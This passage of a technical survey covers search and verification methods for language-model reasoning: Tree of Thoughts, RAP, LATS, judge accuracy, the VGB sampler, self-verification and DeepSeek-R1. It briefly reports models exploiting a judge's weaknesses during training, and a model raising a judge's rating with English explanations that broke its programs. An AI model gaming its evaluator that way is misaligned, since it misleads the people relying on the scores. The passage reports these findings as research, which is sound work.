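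GPT-3.5, a weaker model, gained much less from Tree of Thoughts. It solved 19% of the games, up from 3% with a chain of thought, and needed extra examples in the prompt to do so. When GPT-4 made the proposals and GPT-3.5 rated them, the search solved 64%. With the roles reversed it solved 31%, so good proposals mattered more than good ratings, at least in this game.

The gains were also small on tasks that GPT-4 already handled well. A simple version of Tree of Thoughts raised accuracy from 86% to 90% on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 82% to 83% on 100 yes-or-no questions that depended mainly on knowing facts.

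In a writing task, the model had to write four paragraphs, each ending in a different one of four unrelated sentences. It drafted five plans, voted for the best one, wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. Some of the researchers then compared the passages with ones written using chain of thought, without knowing which was which. They preferred Tree of Thoughts in 41 cases and chain of thought in 21, and found the other 38 about equal. But when GPT-4 scored passages out of 10, repeatedly revising a single draft did slightly better than the search, with 7.67 against 7.56.

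### Backtracking in crosswords

Only the crossword experiment in the paper used depth-first search. Each puzzle had a 5 × 5 board and ten clues, and each thought filled in one word. The program asked the model for candidate words five times, combined the confidence the model expressed in each word, and tried the most likely word first. New words could not change letters that were already on the board.

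After filling in each word, the program worked out which letters were fixed for the remaining clues and asked the model whether each clue still had an answer. With "tasks" in the first row and "motor" in the second, for example, the first word down has to begin with "tm", and no such word fits its clue, "To heap". If the model judged any clue impossible, the program returned to the previous board. It stopped after 100 steps and submitted the board with the most words filled in.

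| Method | Letters correct | Words correct | Puzzles solved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% of attempts |
| Tree of Thoughts | 78% | 60% | 4 |
| Without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 1 |
| Without abandoning "impossible" boards | 65.4% | 41.5% | 1 |
| Best board reached, chosen with the answers | 82.4% | 67.5% | 7 |

Without backtracking, word accuracy fell from 60% to 20%. That version could overwrite earlier words, but it had at most 20 steps rather than 100, which may account for part of the drop.

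The judge also rejected good boards, including some that were already solved, because GPT-4 labelled a rare or obsolete word impossible. One example was "agend", an old form of "agendum", which it labelled a misspelling of "agenda". When the program ignored these verdicts, it found the correct solution to four puzzles, three of which the normal version had failed to solve within 100 steps. It submitted only one of the four solutions, because its rule for choosing the final board picked the wrong board for the other three puzzles. Ignoring the judge still gave worse results overall, since the search then spent most of its steps on hopeless boards.

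### Monte Carlo versions: RAP and LATS

Tree of Thoughts rates a state once and never revises the rating. *Monte Carlo tree search* updates its ratings as it learns how each branch turns out. It came from computer Go, where the program has to allow for an opponent's replies. The version for language models has no opponent, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, explain. Each round has four phases. The program walks down the existing tree to a leaf (*selection*), asks the model for new steps from there (*expansion*), continues from one of them to an ending (*simulation*) and uses the result to update every state on the path (*back-propagation*). During selection, it picks the step a from state s that maximises

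Q(s, a) + w √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

where Q is the average result so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of times the program has taken that step, and w sets how much to favour neglected steps. Suppose that w = 1 and a state has had ten visits, eight to a step averaging 0.6 and two to a step averaging 0.4. The first scores 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14 and the second 0.4 + 1.07 = 1.47, so the program tries the weaker-looking step again.

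In Reasoning via Planning (RAP), the model also predicts what each step would do. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested it on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given arrangement. Code listed the legal moves, and the model, LLaMA-33B, predicted the arrangement of blocks after each one. Each move's rating combined the probability the model assigned to it with the number of goal conditions the predicted arrangement met.

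| Method | 2-step plans | 4-step plans | 6-step plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 10 rounds | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |

Some of this advantage came from the list of legal moves, because a chain of thought could fail by proposing an illegal move. Doubling the number of rounds helped considerably with the long plans but made little difference to the short ones.

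*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the predictions with real observations. Its program, LATS, carries out an action, such as a Wikipedia search, and the model scores the new state after reading the result. The state's rating is λ × LM(s) + (1 − λ) × SC(s), where LM is the model's score, SC rewards actions that came up repeatedly in sampling, and λ sets the balance between them. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong, and the program includes it in later prompts. Unlike the depth-first search in Tree of Thoughts, LATS therefore keeps a record of the failure when it goes back to an earlier state.

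On the Game of 24 with GPT-3.5, LATS solved 44%, RAP 40% and Tree of Thoughts 20%, close to the 19% in its original paper. On 100 HotpotQA questions, LATS answered 63% correctly, compared with 38% for the best of 50 ReAct runs. In that test, however, the system received feedback on whether each answer was right, which isn't possible when nobody knows the answer. Accuracy fell to 58% without the written explanations and to 37% without the model's score.

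Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LATS must be able to return to earlier states, which is easy with text but impossible in some environments.

| Question | Tree of Thoughts, Game of 24 | Tree of Thoughts, crosswords | RAP | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step? | Code keeps the five best-rated states | Code follows the best-rated word | Code, using the selection formula | Code, using the selection formula |
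| Where is the state kept? | In the program | In the program | In the program, as the model's predictions | In the program and in the environment |
| Who judges progress? | The model | The model | The model's probabilities and a count of goals met | The model, then the environment |
| What does a backtrack restore? | Nothing, as there is no backtracking | The previous board | An earlier predicted state | The earlier text, with notes on failures |
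| Who decides to stop? | Code, after three steps | Code, after 100 steps | Code, after a set number of rounds | The environment on success, or the budget |

### Guarantees that the search loses

Classical search algorithms have proven guarantees. For example, if a textbook breadth-first search of a finite tree ends without finding a solution, the tree contains none. Sharon compares twelve designs, including Tree of Thoughts, RAP and LATS, with classical search and finds several places where the proofs no longer apply.

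The successors of a state are random samples, so they may not include the step the search needs. If the model produces the right step in 5% of its samples, five independent samples will miss it 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The breadth-first version extends each state only once, so it can't recover a missed step, however accurate the judge is. Monte Carlo tree search can partly compensate by sampling again from the same state. But the proofs that it eventually finds the best step assume that the ratings converge with repeated visits, and a language model's ratings may not.

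The program also fails to notice when it has reached the same position twice. In the game with 4, 9, 10 and 13, at least four routes lead to the pair 4 and 6:

- 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6
- 10 − 4 = 6, then 13 − 9 = 4
- 13 − 10 = 3, then 9 − 3 = 6
- 9 + 10 = 19, then 19 − 13 = 6

A state is a sequence of thoughts, so the program treats these as four different states. With b = 5, they could take up four of the five places. That does no harm here, because 4 and 6 lead to the solution, but four copies of a dead end would leave only one place for anything else. For arithmetic, a few lines of code could find duplicates by comparing the remaining numbers. Two differently worded paragraphs of reasoning are much harder to compare, and Sharon regards reliable detection of duplicates as an open problem.

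A further loss is that none of the twelve designs guides its search with estimates calculated from an explicit model of the problem. The classical algorithm A\* adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost and extends the state with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, A\* is certain to find the lowest-cost solution. The twelve designs instead use a language model or another learned function, which usually rates how promising a state looks rather than how far it is from the goal. RAP comes closest in Blocksworld, where code counts the goals met, but it counts them in an arrangement that the language model predicted. Many of the designs use exact checks, but only to test finished solutions.

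### What larger budgets buy

A search program can use as much computing as its owner will pay for. Two studies from 2026 measured whether more computing improves the answers, but they used small Llama models that are not reasoning models, which limits what they show about current systems.

*Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared two successors of Tree of Thoughts. DPTS is a Monte Carlo tree search. To avoid duplicates, SSDP compares steps as lists of numbers, as Auto-GPT's memory did with passages, and merges a new step with a neighbouring one if their similarity is above 0.75. It then permanently discards the unexplored continuations of one of the two. The researchers gave each method between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens per problem and recorded how often it reached any final answer, right or wrong. The problems came from GSM8K and from Math500, a harder set with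 problems up to competition level.

| Problems and model | DPTS, 3,000 tokens | DPTS, 10,000 tokens | SSDP, 3,000 tokens | SSDP, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500, 3 billion parameters | 29.4% | 71.2% | 68.8% | 81.8% |
| Math500, 8 billion parameters | 26.0% | 68.8% | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K, 3 billion parameters | 50.0% | 69.7% | 42.7% | 41.7% |
| GSM8K, 8 billion parameters | 67.4% | 99.2% | 94.2% | 93.6% |

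DPTS starts slowly, because its ratings are mostly noise until it has completed enough attempts. On Math500 with the smaller model, its accuracy rose from 23.4% at the lowest budget to 45.5% at the highest. SSDP reaches an answer sooner but then runs out of states to extend. It used about 2,000 tokens per problem whether it was allowed 3,000 or 10,000. On GSM8K with the smaller model, it ran out of states in 1,308 of its 1,319 searches at the lowest budget, and its accuracy stayed around 24%.

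Mahila and colleagues suspect that the smaller model gives similar numbers to different steps, so SSDP merges too many of them. Merging therefore reduced wasted effort on duplicates but lost real alternatives, which was a worse problem. The study didn't include a plain chain of thought or a majority vote for comparison, so we can't tell whether either search was worth the extra computation.

More search can even lower accuracy. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) tested a search modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program. They trained Llama2-7B on each task, then a separate judge on 51 sampled solutions per problem, labelled right or wrong. In the failed searches they examined, the program had mostly visited a few steps it had favoured early and neglected better ones. A larger search budget made the imbalance worse, because the program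 chose its next step by the number of visits.

ReSCALE divides the simulation budget in advance by *sequential halving*. With 24 simulations and 8 candidate steps, it gives each candidate one simulation in the first round and eliminates the worse half. The remaining four get two simulations each in the second round, and the last two get four each in the third. Every candidate is tried, and one that is favoured early can't use the whole budget. ReSCALE also adds a random number to each candidate's initial score, so the selection varies but never includes the same candidate twice.

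| Budget (tokens on GSM8K) | GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game of 24, AlphaZero-style | Game of 24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (500 to 2,000) | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium (6,000 to 8,000) | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large (16,000 to 18,000) | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

In a separate test on GSM8K, removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the random numbers lowered it by 1.7. ReSCALE prevents the decline, but large budgets still bring little benefit for the extra tokens. On GSM8K, going from the medium to the large budget more than doubled the tokens and raised accuracy by half a point, less than the variation between settings.

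The simplest alternative was best-of-n, in which the same trained judge picked one of 32 complete answers. On GSM8K it scored 53.4% using 3,500 tokens, while the AlphaZero-style search used roughly five times as many tokens for about the same accuracy. On the Game of 24 it scored only 54.1%, around 30 points below both tree searches at medium and large budgets. Searching over complete answers works poorly in that game because most of them make an unrecoverable mistake in the first equation.

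## How accurate the judge of partial solutions must be

All the searches in the previous section depend on a judge to choose which partial solutions to extend. In the crossword experiment, the judge even rejected some finished boards that were correct. A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each harms a search differently.

### Rejecting good states and keeping bad ones

A judge makes a *false rejection* when it discards a state that could still have led to a solution. A beam search then loses every solution beneath that state. Suppose a puzzle has only one path to a solution and the judge wrongly rejects a good state 10% of the time, independently at each level. The path survives three levels with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and ten levels with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. For a 73% chance over ten levels, the judge could reject only about 3% of good states. At the 10% rate, a second, independent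 path to a solution raises the chance that at least one path survives ten levels from 0.35 to 1 − 0.65² ≈ 0.58.

A *false acceptance* keeps a state that leads nowhere. The search then wastes calls extending it, and in a beam search the state also takes up a place. Suppose a beam has five places and 2 of 40 candidates are good. If the judge accepts both good candidates and 20% of the other 38, about eight bad candidates are also eligible for the five places. Unless the ratings separate them further, each good candidate has only about an even chance of staying in the search.

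A single accuracy figure can hide both problems. In this example, a judge that rejected all 40 candidates would be 95% accurate.

### A test of judges from 2024

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate a judge has to be for search to pay off. They divided each system into a generator, which writes candidate solutions, a discriminator, which is their term for the judge, and a planning method, which is the program connecting the two. The generator was always CodeLlama-13B, a small model for writing code. They compared three planning methods:

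- *Re-ranking*: the generator writes five complete programs and the code returns the one with the highest rating. This is best-of-n with n = 5.
- *Iterative correction*: the generator revises the best-rated program for up to ten rounds. The code stops early if the rating exceeds 0.99 or has not improved for three rounds.
- *Tree search*: the generator adds a line or clause to the best-rated partial program, then completes the result in several ways. The new step receives the highest rating among its completions.

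One task was to translate questions into SQL, a database query language, using 400 questions from the Spider dataset and 300 from the harder Bird dataset. The other was to solve 500 GSM8K word problems by writing Python programs.

Chen and colleagues first simulated judges of different accuracy. Their code compared each program's result with the correct one to get a true score s, then replaced s with 1 − s in a chosen share of cases. Re-ranking improved steadily as the judge became more accurate. Tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction when the judge was at most 80% accurate, but improved sharply at 90% and began to overtake them. They concluded that tree search and iterative correction need a judge that is at least 90% accurate to be clearly better than re-ranking. The 90% threshold is low for iterative correction, whose results usually matched those of re-ranking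 until the judge was perfect.

Tree search is so sensitive to the judge's accuracy partly because it gives each step the highest rating among its completions. If a step has five completions, all wrong, and the judge is right 80% of the time, the chance that at least one gets a high rating by mistake is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%. At 90% accuracy, it is still 41%.

Each real judge was a language model asked whether a program was correct, and its probability of "Yes" was the rating. The judge's score was how often a correct program got a higher rating than a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 67% on Spider and 64% on Bird, while GPT-4 Turbo scored about 76% on both. CodeLlama-13B did no better than guessing on Bird, and in half of the 50 mistakes examined, it had given the higher rating to a program that would not run. Running each program and showing the judge the output raised GPT-3.5's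 scores to 90% on Spider and 89% on Bird.

The final evaluation used a CodeLlama judge trained for the task. Without any judge, a single program was correct 62.3% of the time on Spider and 16.0% on Bird.

| Questions and judge | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, trained judge | 61.5% | 51.7% | 56.0% |
| Spider, trained judge with program output | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
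| Spider, perfect judge | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
| Bird, trained judge | 14.3% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Bird, trained judge with program output | 23.7% | 26.3% | 21.7% |
| Bird, perfect judge | 27.0% | 32.7% | 29.3% |

When the judge was not given the program output, all three methods did worse than using no judge. The advanced methods were significantly better than re-ranking only with a perfect judge, and on GSM8K they were not significantly better even then. GPT-3.5 with program output reached 90% accuracy as a judge on Spider, but tree search still scored 66.0% with it, compared with 67.0% for re-ranking. The simulated judges made their mistakes at random, whereas a real judge may repeatedly favour the same kind of wrong program.

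On GSM8K, when CodeLlama judged its own programs, iterative correction reduced accuracy to 10.2%, compared with 39.4% for a single attempt. When asked to fix a program, the model copied it and added explanations in English. The explanations shared words with the problem, so the judge raised its rating, but the program no longer ran. On Spider, re-ranking got 37 questions right that iterative correction got wrong. In 15 of them, iterative correction had found the right query and then replaced it with a wrong one that the judge rated higher.

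Tree search was also slow. With the trained judge and program output, a Bird question took 16 seconds with re-ranking, 85 with iterative correction and 266 with tree search. Chen and colleagues say tree search is at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other two methods. This was true of re-ranking in their timings with real judges, but tree search took only 3 to 10 times as long as iterative correction.

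The models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the advice that follows from them has lasted longer. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues recommend tree search when the final answer can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming. They prefer re-ranking or a small vote when the judge is weak, the problem is easy or judging uses up most of the budget.

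### How small errors grow over a long answer

The judges in that study rated complete programs, because the researchers found in a preliminary test that models struggled to rate partial ones. To analyse errors about partial answers, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, start from what a perfect judge would report. When every complete answer is either right or wrong, the *value* of a partial answer is the probability that the model would reach a right answer if it kept sampling from there:

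V(y₁…y_h) = P(the complete answer is right | y₁…y_h)

A partial answer can be free of errors and still have a low value. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may correctly restate a problem without getting any closer to solving it.

Exact values usually take too much computation, so developers train a judge to estimate them from sampled continuations. The estimate V̂ has an error factor of 1 + e if it always lies between V / (1 + e) and (1 + e)V, where V is the true value. With e = 0.1, the estimate for a partial answer with a true value of 50% can be anywhere from about 45% to 55%.

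Rohatgi and colleagues use a three-letter example to show how much harm this can do. A model writes H letters, each a, b or c with equal probability, and an answer is right if it contains no c. A partial answer of h letters without a c has the value (2/3)^(H−h). The sampler should produce right answers in the same proportions as the model would, so every string of H a's and b's should be equally likely. With exact values, the sampler can easily do this by choosing each letter with a probability proportional to the model's probability for that letter times the value of the resulting partial answer. It then picks a and b with probability 1/2 each and never picks c.

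Suppose the judge overrates a partial answer by a factor of 1 + e whenever its last letter is a. The sampler then picks a with probability (1 + e)/(2 + e), or 52.4% for e = 0.1. The answers still contain no c, but the expected number of a's in 100 letters is 52.4 instead of 50, a shift of about half a standard deviation. In 10,000 letters, it is 5,238 instead of 5,000, a shift of almost five standard deviations. The shift grows in proportion to H, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √H.

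*Total variation distance* measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that never overlap. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in this example the distance grows at least in proportion to e√H until it nears its maximum. For e = 0.1, e√H reaches 1 when the length H is 100, but by a normal approximation the distance itself is about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

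In a second example, the judge gives each value one step late. Its rating doesn't depend on the latest choice, so a sampler that only moves forward does no better than one without a judge. But the rating shows whether the previous choice was good, which would be useful to a sampler that could go back.

### VGB, a sampler that steps back at random

Rohatgi and colleagues designed such a sampler, called VGB. It holds one partial answer at a time and repeatedly chooses between adding a piece of text and removing the last piece. The odds depend on these weights:

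- removing the last piece: V̂(current answer)
- adding a piece z: P(z | current answer) × V̂(current answer + z)

Before each move, VGB also tosses a coin to decide whether to stay where it is. Without these pauses, it would alternate between answers with an odd and an even number of pieces, so its chance of being at a particular answer would never settle. In the three-letter example with e = 0.1, the chances in the middle of an answer, ignoring the coin, are as follows:

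| Judge and last letter | Step back | Add a | Add b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact judge, either letter | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Judge that overrates a, last letter a | 51.2% | 25.6% | 23.3% |
| Judge that overrates a, last letter b | 48.8% | 26.8% | 24.4% |

The faulty judge makes VGB more likely both to add an "a" and to remove one. Overrating a partial answer multiplies the weight for entering it and the weight for stepping back from it by the same factor, so the two effects cancel out over a long run. The share of time VGB spends at a given complete answer then depends only on the model's probability for that answer and on the final check. Errors about partial answers affect only how long VGB takes to reach these proportions.

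The main proof requires an exact check of complete answers and an error factor of at most 1 + e for every partial answer. Under these conditions, VGB comes as close to the target as desired in about H²(1 + e)⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 letters (H = 100), that is on the order of 10,000 steps, compared with 100 for a sampler that only moves forward. VGB may stop at an incomplete answer and then has to run again. Repeated runs bring the total to about H³ steps, which a known modification reduces to about H².

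No value of e in the error condition covers the common mistake of rating a good state zero, as when the judge labels a solvable board "impossible". VGB can correct for nonzero ratings that are too high or too low, but it never enters a state rated zero, so it cannot correct for this mistake.

A second proof only requires the errors to be small on average, and there is no exact check at the end, so the guarantee is much weaker. Most answers that should be common get a probability not too far below the correct one, but the allowed gap grows with the length, and the number of steps grows with H⁵.

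Most of the experiments used trained judges. In one, a small model had to complete balanced strings of 32 brackets. The researchers gave it an opening of 16 round brackets, which it handled much less well than square ones because its training data contained mostly square brackets. They compared VGB with methods that add several brackets at a time and keep a good candidate. None of the settings they tried for those methods beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct answers.

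In another experiment, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, wrote test cases for a Python function that adds an item to a list. An exact check ensured that both VGB and a forward-only sampler produced valid tests, so the experiment compared the variety of those tests. VGB matched the target distribution of test lengths better, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2 for the forward-only sampler. The two samplers were about equal in the types of object they used and in the share of distinct tests, which was 37% for both.

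These gains are modest, and most required more computation. The experimental version of VGB also stopped at the first complete answer, a case the proofs don't cover. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the method from text to continuous data and reports the same trade-off, in which larger errors slow the sampler but don't change its target.

| Question | VGB |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step? | Code, at random, with odds from the model and the judge |
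| Where is the state kept? | In the program, as a single partial answer |
| Who judges progress? | A trained judge, then an exact checker if there is one |
| What does a backtrack restore? | The answer without its last piece, and with no record of what was removed |
| Who decides to stop? | Code, after a set number of steps or at the first complete answer |

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) shows how much backtracking can shorten a search. If each of 20 steps has an even chance of leading to a dead end, a single forward run succeeds about once in a million attempts. A search that recognises each dead end and returns to the last good state needs 40 steps on average. The judge in the paper estimates the number of steps remaining. If its errors are random and independent, the paper proves that repeated estimates can compensate for them. If the errors are arbitrary,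 within a factor of 1 ± e, it proves that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to work. This doesn't contradict the result for VGB, because the two judges estimate different things. With 100 steps remaining, a 10% error is ten steps, far more than the progress from one good step.

Fadeeva and colleagues use randomness but don't return to earlier steps. Their program accepts each proposed step with a probability based on the judge's ratings, builds several answers this way and chooses among them by vote. They report higher average accuracy than beam search on five sets of problems, using generators with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters.

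### Models judging their own work

Early systems often used the same model to generate and judge solutions, on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Research from 2023 and 2024 cast doubt on this assumption. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that models without outside feedback rejected some of their own correct solutions. The gains other researchers reported from self-correction may have depended on using the true answer to decide when to stop. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) addressed the same weakness in reasoning and planning tasks.

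In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters, including reasoning models, on nine sets of problems. They measured *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12) ≈ 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the judge accepts 80% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 3 points.

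Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from a judge in a different model family. Better problem-solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from related models. For the reasoning models, part of the explanation may be that they had already checked their work, so a second check by the same model had less to add. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

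*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so, and that they also became good at judging other models' solutions. The early results therefore show that prompting a model to check its own work was often not enough, not that self-checking is impossible.

Asking more judges doesn't necessarily help, because they can make the same mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed verdicts by eight language-model judges on answers to Math500 problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the final success rate barely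 changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine verdicts improved the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

### When the final checker accepts wrong answers

Sampling answers until one passes a final check avoids judging partial solutions, but the success rate then depends on the checker. For example, a wrong program can pass unit tests if they are incomplete. More attempts don't solve this, because they produce more wrong programs that pass as well as more correct ones.

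Iyengar gives an exact formula for the resulting limit. Let p be the chance that one attempt is correct and f the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. If it accepts every correct answer, it passes an attempt with probability s = p + f(1 − p). After N attempts, the chance of submitting a correct answer, chosen at random from those that passed, is

S = (p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, S approaches p / s, the share of passing answers that are correct. The following figures assume f = 5%.

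| Attempts | Easier problem (p = 20%): correct answer found | Easier problem: correct answer submitted | Harder problem (p = 2%): correct answer found | Harder problem: correct answer submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 78% | 18% | 15% |
| 100 | 100% | 83% | 87% | 29% |

The same checker is much less useful on the harder problem, because most of the answers that pass are wrong.

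In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit with HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. They used its original tests as the checker and a much more thorough set to determine which programs were really correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to fail the thorough ones. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

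Iyengar's finding from the same tasks seems to be the opposite because the two studies count different things. The original tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a weak model. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to detect. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong.

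Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejections less serious when the system can try again, but some systems get only one attempt. In Iyengar's analysis of an agent that repairs software, submitting a single repair without any check solved 32.5% of the issues. Requiring a language-model judge to approve the repair first lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct repairs and the agent had no others to submit.

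The best number of attempts also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty one that passed. Even when computing was free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because later attempts mattered mainly for hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. When the penalty exceeded 1, the best number for some weak models was zero.

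## Backtracking inside a single chain of thought

A reasoning model can do much of what a search program does without external code to run the search. It proposes a step, judges the result and returns to an earlier point, all in one continuous text. The context window is the search's only memory, because no code stores the partial solutions.

### A search written out as text

CountDown is a version of the Game of 24 in which the target changes from game to game. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, print a written-out search for the numbers 96, 11, 78 and 22 with a target of 16. In shortened form, it goes like this:

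```
W1   Numbers 96, 11, 78, 22. Target 16.
W2   96 − 78 = 18, leaving 11, 22, 18
W3       22 − 11 = 11, leaving 18, 11
W4           18 − 11 = 7, no
W5           18 + 11 = 29, no
W6   Back to 11, 22, 18
W7       18 − 11 = 7, leaving 22, 7
W8           22 − 7 = 15, no
W9           22 + 7 = 29, no
W10  Back to 11, 22, 18
W11      22 / 11 = 2, leaving 18, 2
W12          18 − 2 = 16, solved
```

The model backtracks at W6 and W10 by copying the numbers 11, 22 and 18 again below the failed attempts. A model can miscopy a state, whereas a search program restores a stored state exactly.

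Long texts also take more computation per token, because the computation for each new token draws on every token before it. A text of 4,096 tokens has about 8.4 million pairs of tokens, while eight separate texts of 512 tokens have about 1 million in total. The rest of the computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, so the overall difference is smaller. By the formula that Qin and colleagues use, a model with 17 million parameters needs about 40% more computation for the long text than for the eight short ones. For a single text of 65,536 tokens, the same model would need about eight times as much computation as for 128 texts of 512 tokens.

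| Question | Search written out in a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step? | The model |
| Where is the state kept? | In the context window |
| Who judges progress? | The model |
| What does a backtrack restore? | A copy of the earlier state, with the failures still in view |
| Who decides to stop? | The model, or a limit on tokens |

### Training on searches, including the failed ones

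Textbooks usually print the solution to a problem without the failed attempts, so a model trained on them gets few examples of recovering from a mistake. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran twelve conventional search strategies, all variants of breadth-first and depth-first search, on CountDown problems and wrote out 500,000 of the searches as text, including the failed attempts. Only 57% of these searches reached the target. The researchers trained one 250-million-parameter model on these texts and another of the same size on 500,000 correct solutions without detours.

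On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of the problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on solutions, even though it had seen far fewer correct solutions (285,000). But the two models did not have equal computation. The searching model could try many possibilities within its 4,096 tokens, while the other wrote one short solution.

The searching model did slightly worse than the average of the conventional strategies, but its task was harder. It had to do its own arithmetic, which code did for the conventional strategies, and it made about two errors per search. It also had to estimate how promising a state was without writing the estimate down, because the training texts recorded states and backtracks but not heuristic values. The states it visited didn't closely match those of any one strategy. The largest overlap was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, with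 a form of depth-first search.

Further training on correctness raised the model's accuracy by five or six percentage points. The improved models solved about 36% of 10,000 training problems on which the original search had failed, and about 4% of 10,000 problems that none of the twelve strategies could solve. This is some evidence that a model can solve problems that the searches it learned from could not, although 4% is a small share.

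Gandhi and colleagues expected search programs like Tree of Thoughts to remain more efficient on realistic tasks in the short term, though they thought searches written out in the model's text might later overtake them. One obstacle was the length of these written-out searches, which could reach 60,000 tokens when a problem had five starting numbers instead of four.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the word "wait"

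The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to backtrack without written-out searches to imitate. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, rewarding it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answers in the required format. DeepSeek did not use a judge to rate the reasoning itself, because it had found that models learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses during long training.

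For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, the rest earn nothing, and all have the same format points. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely, including any wrong turns and corrections. An answer that recovers from a mistake earns as much as one that makes none, so if recovering from mistakes leads to more right answers, the model will learn to do it more often.

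During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer. DeepSeek counted how often the answers used ten words that it took as signs of reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that the count rose to five to seven times its starting level. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became much more frequent after training step 8,000.

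These counts are weak evidence of backtracking. The ten words include "but" and "however", which often have nothing to do with checking, and longer answers contain more of most words. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an answer at about step 8,200, close to when "wait" became frequent.

The paper's best-known example has the same problem, because the model returns to an earlier state but doesn't try a different step from there. While solving an equation with nested square roots, the model stops, writes that this is an "aha moment" and starts again from the beginning. It then squares both sides and isolates the inner root, exactly as it did before.

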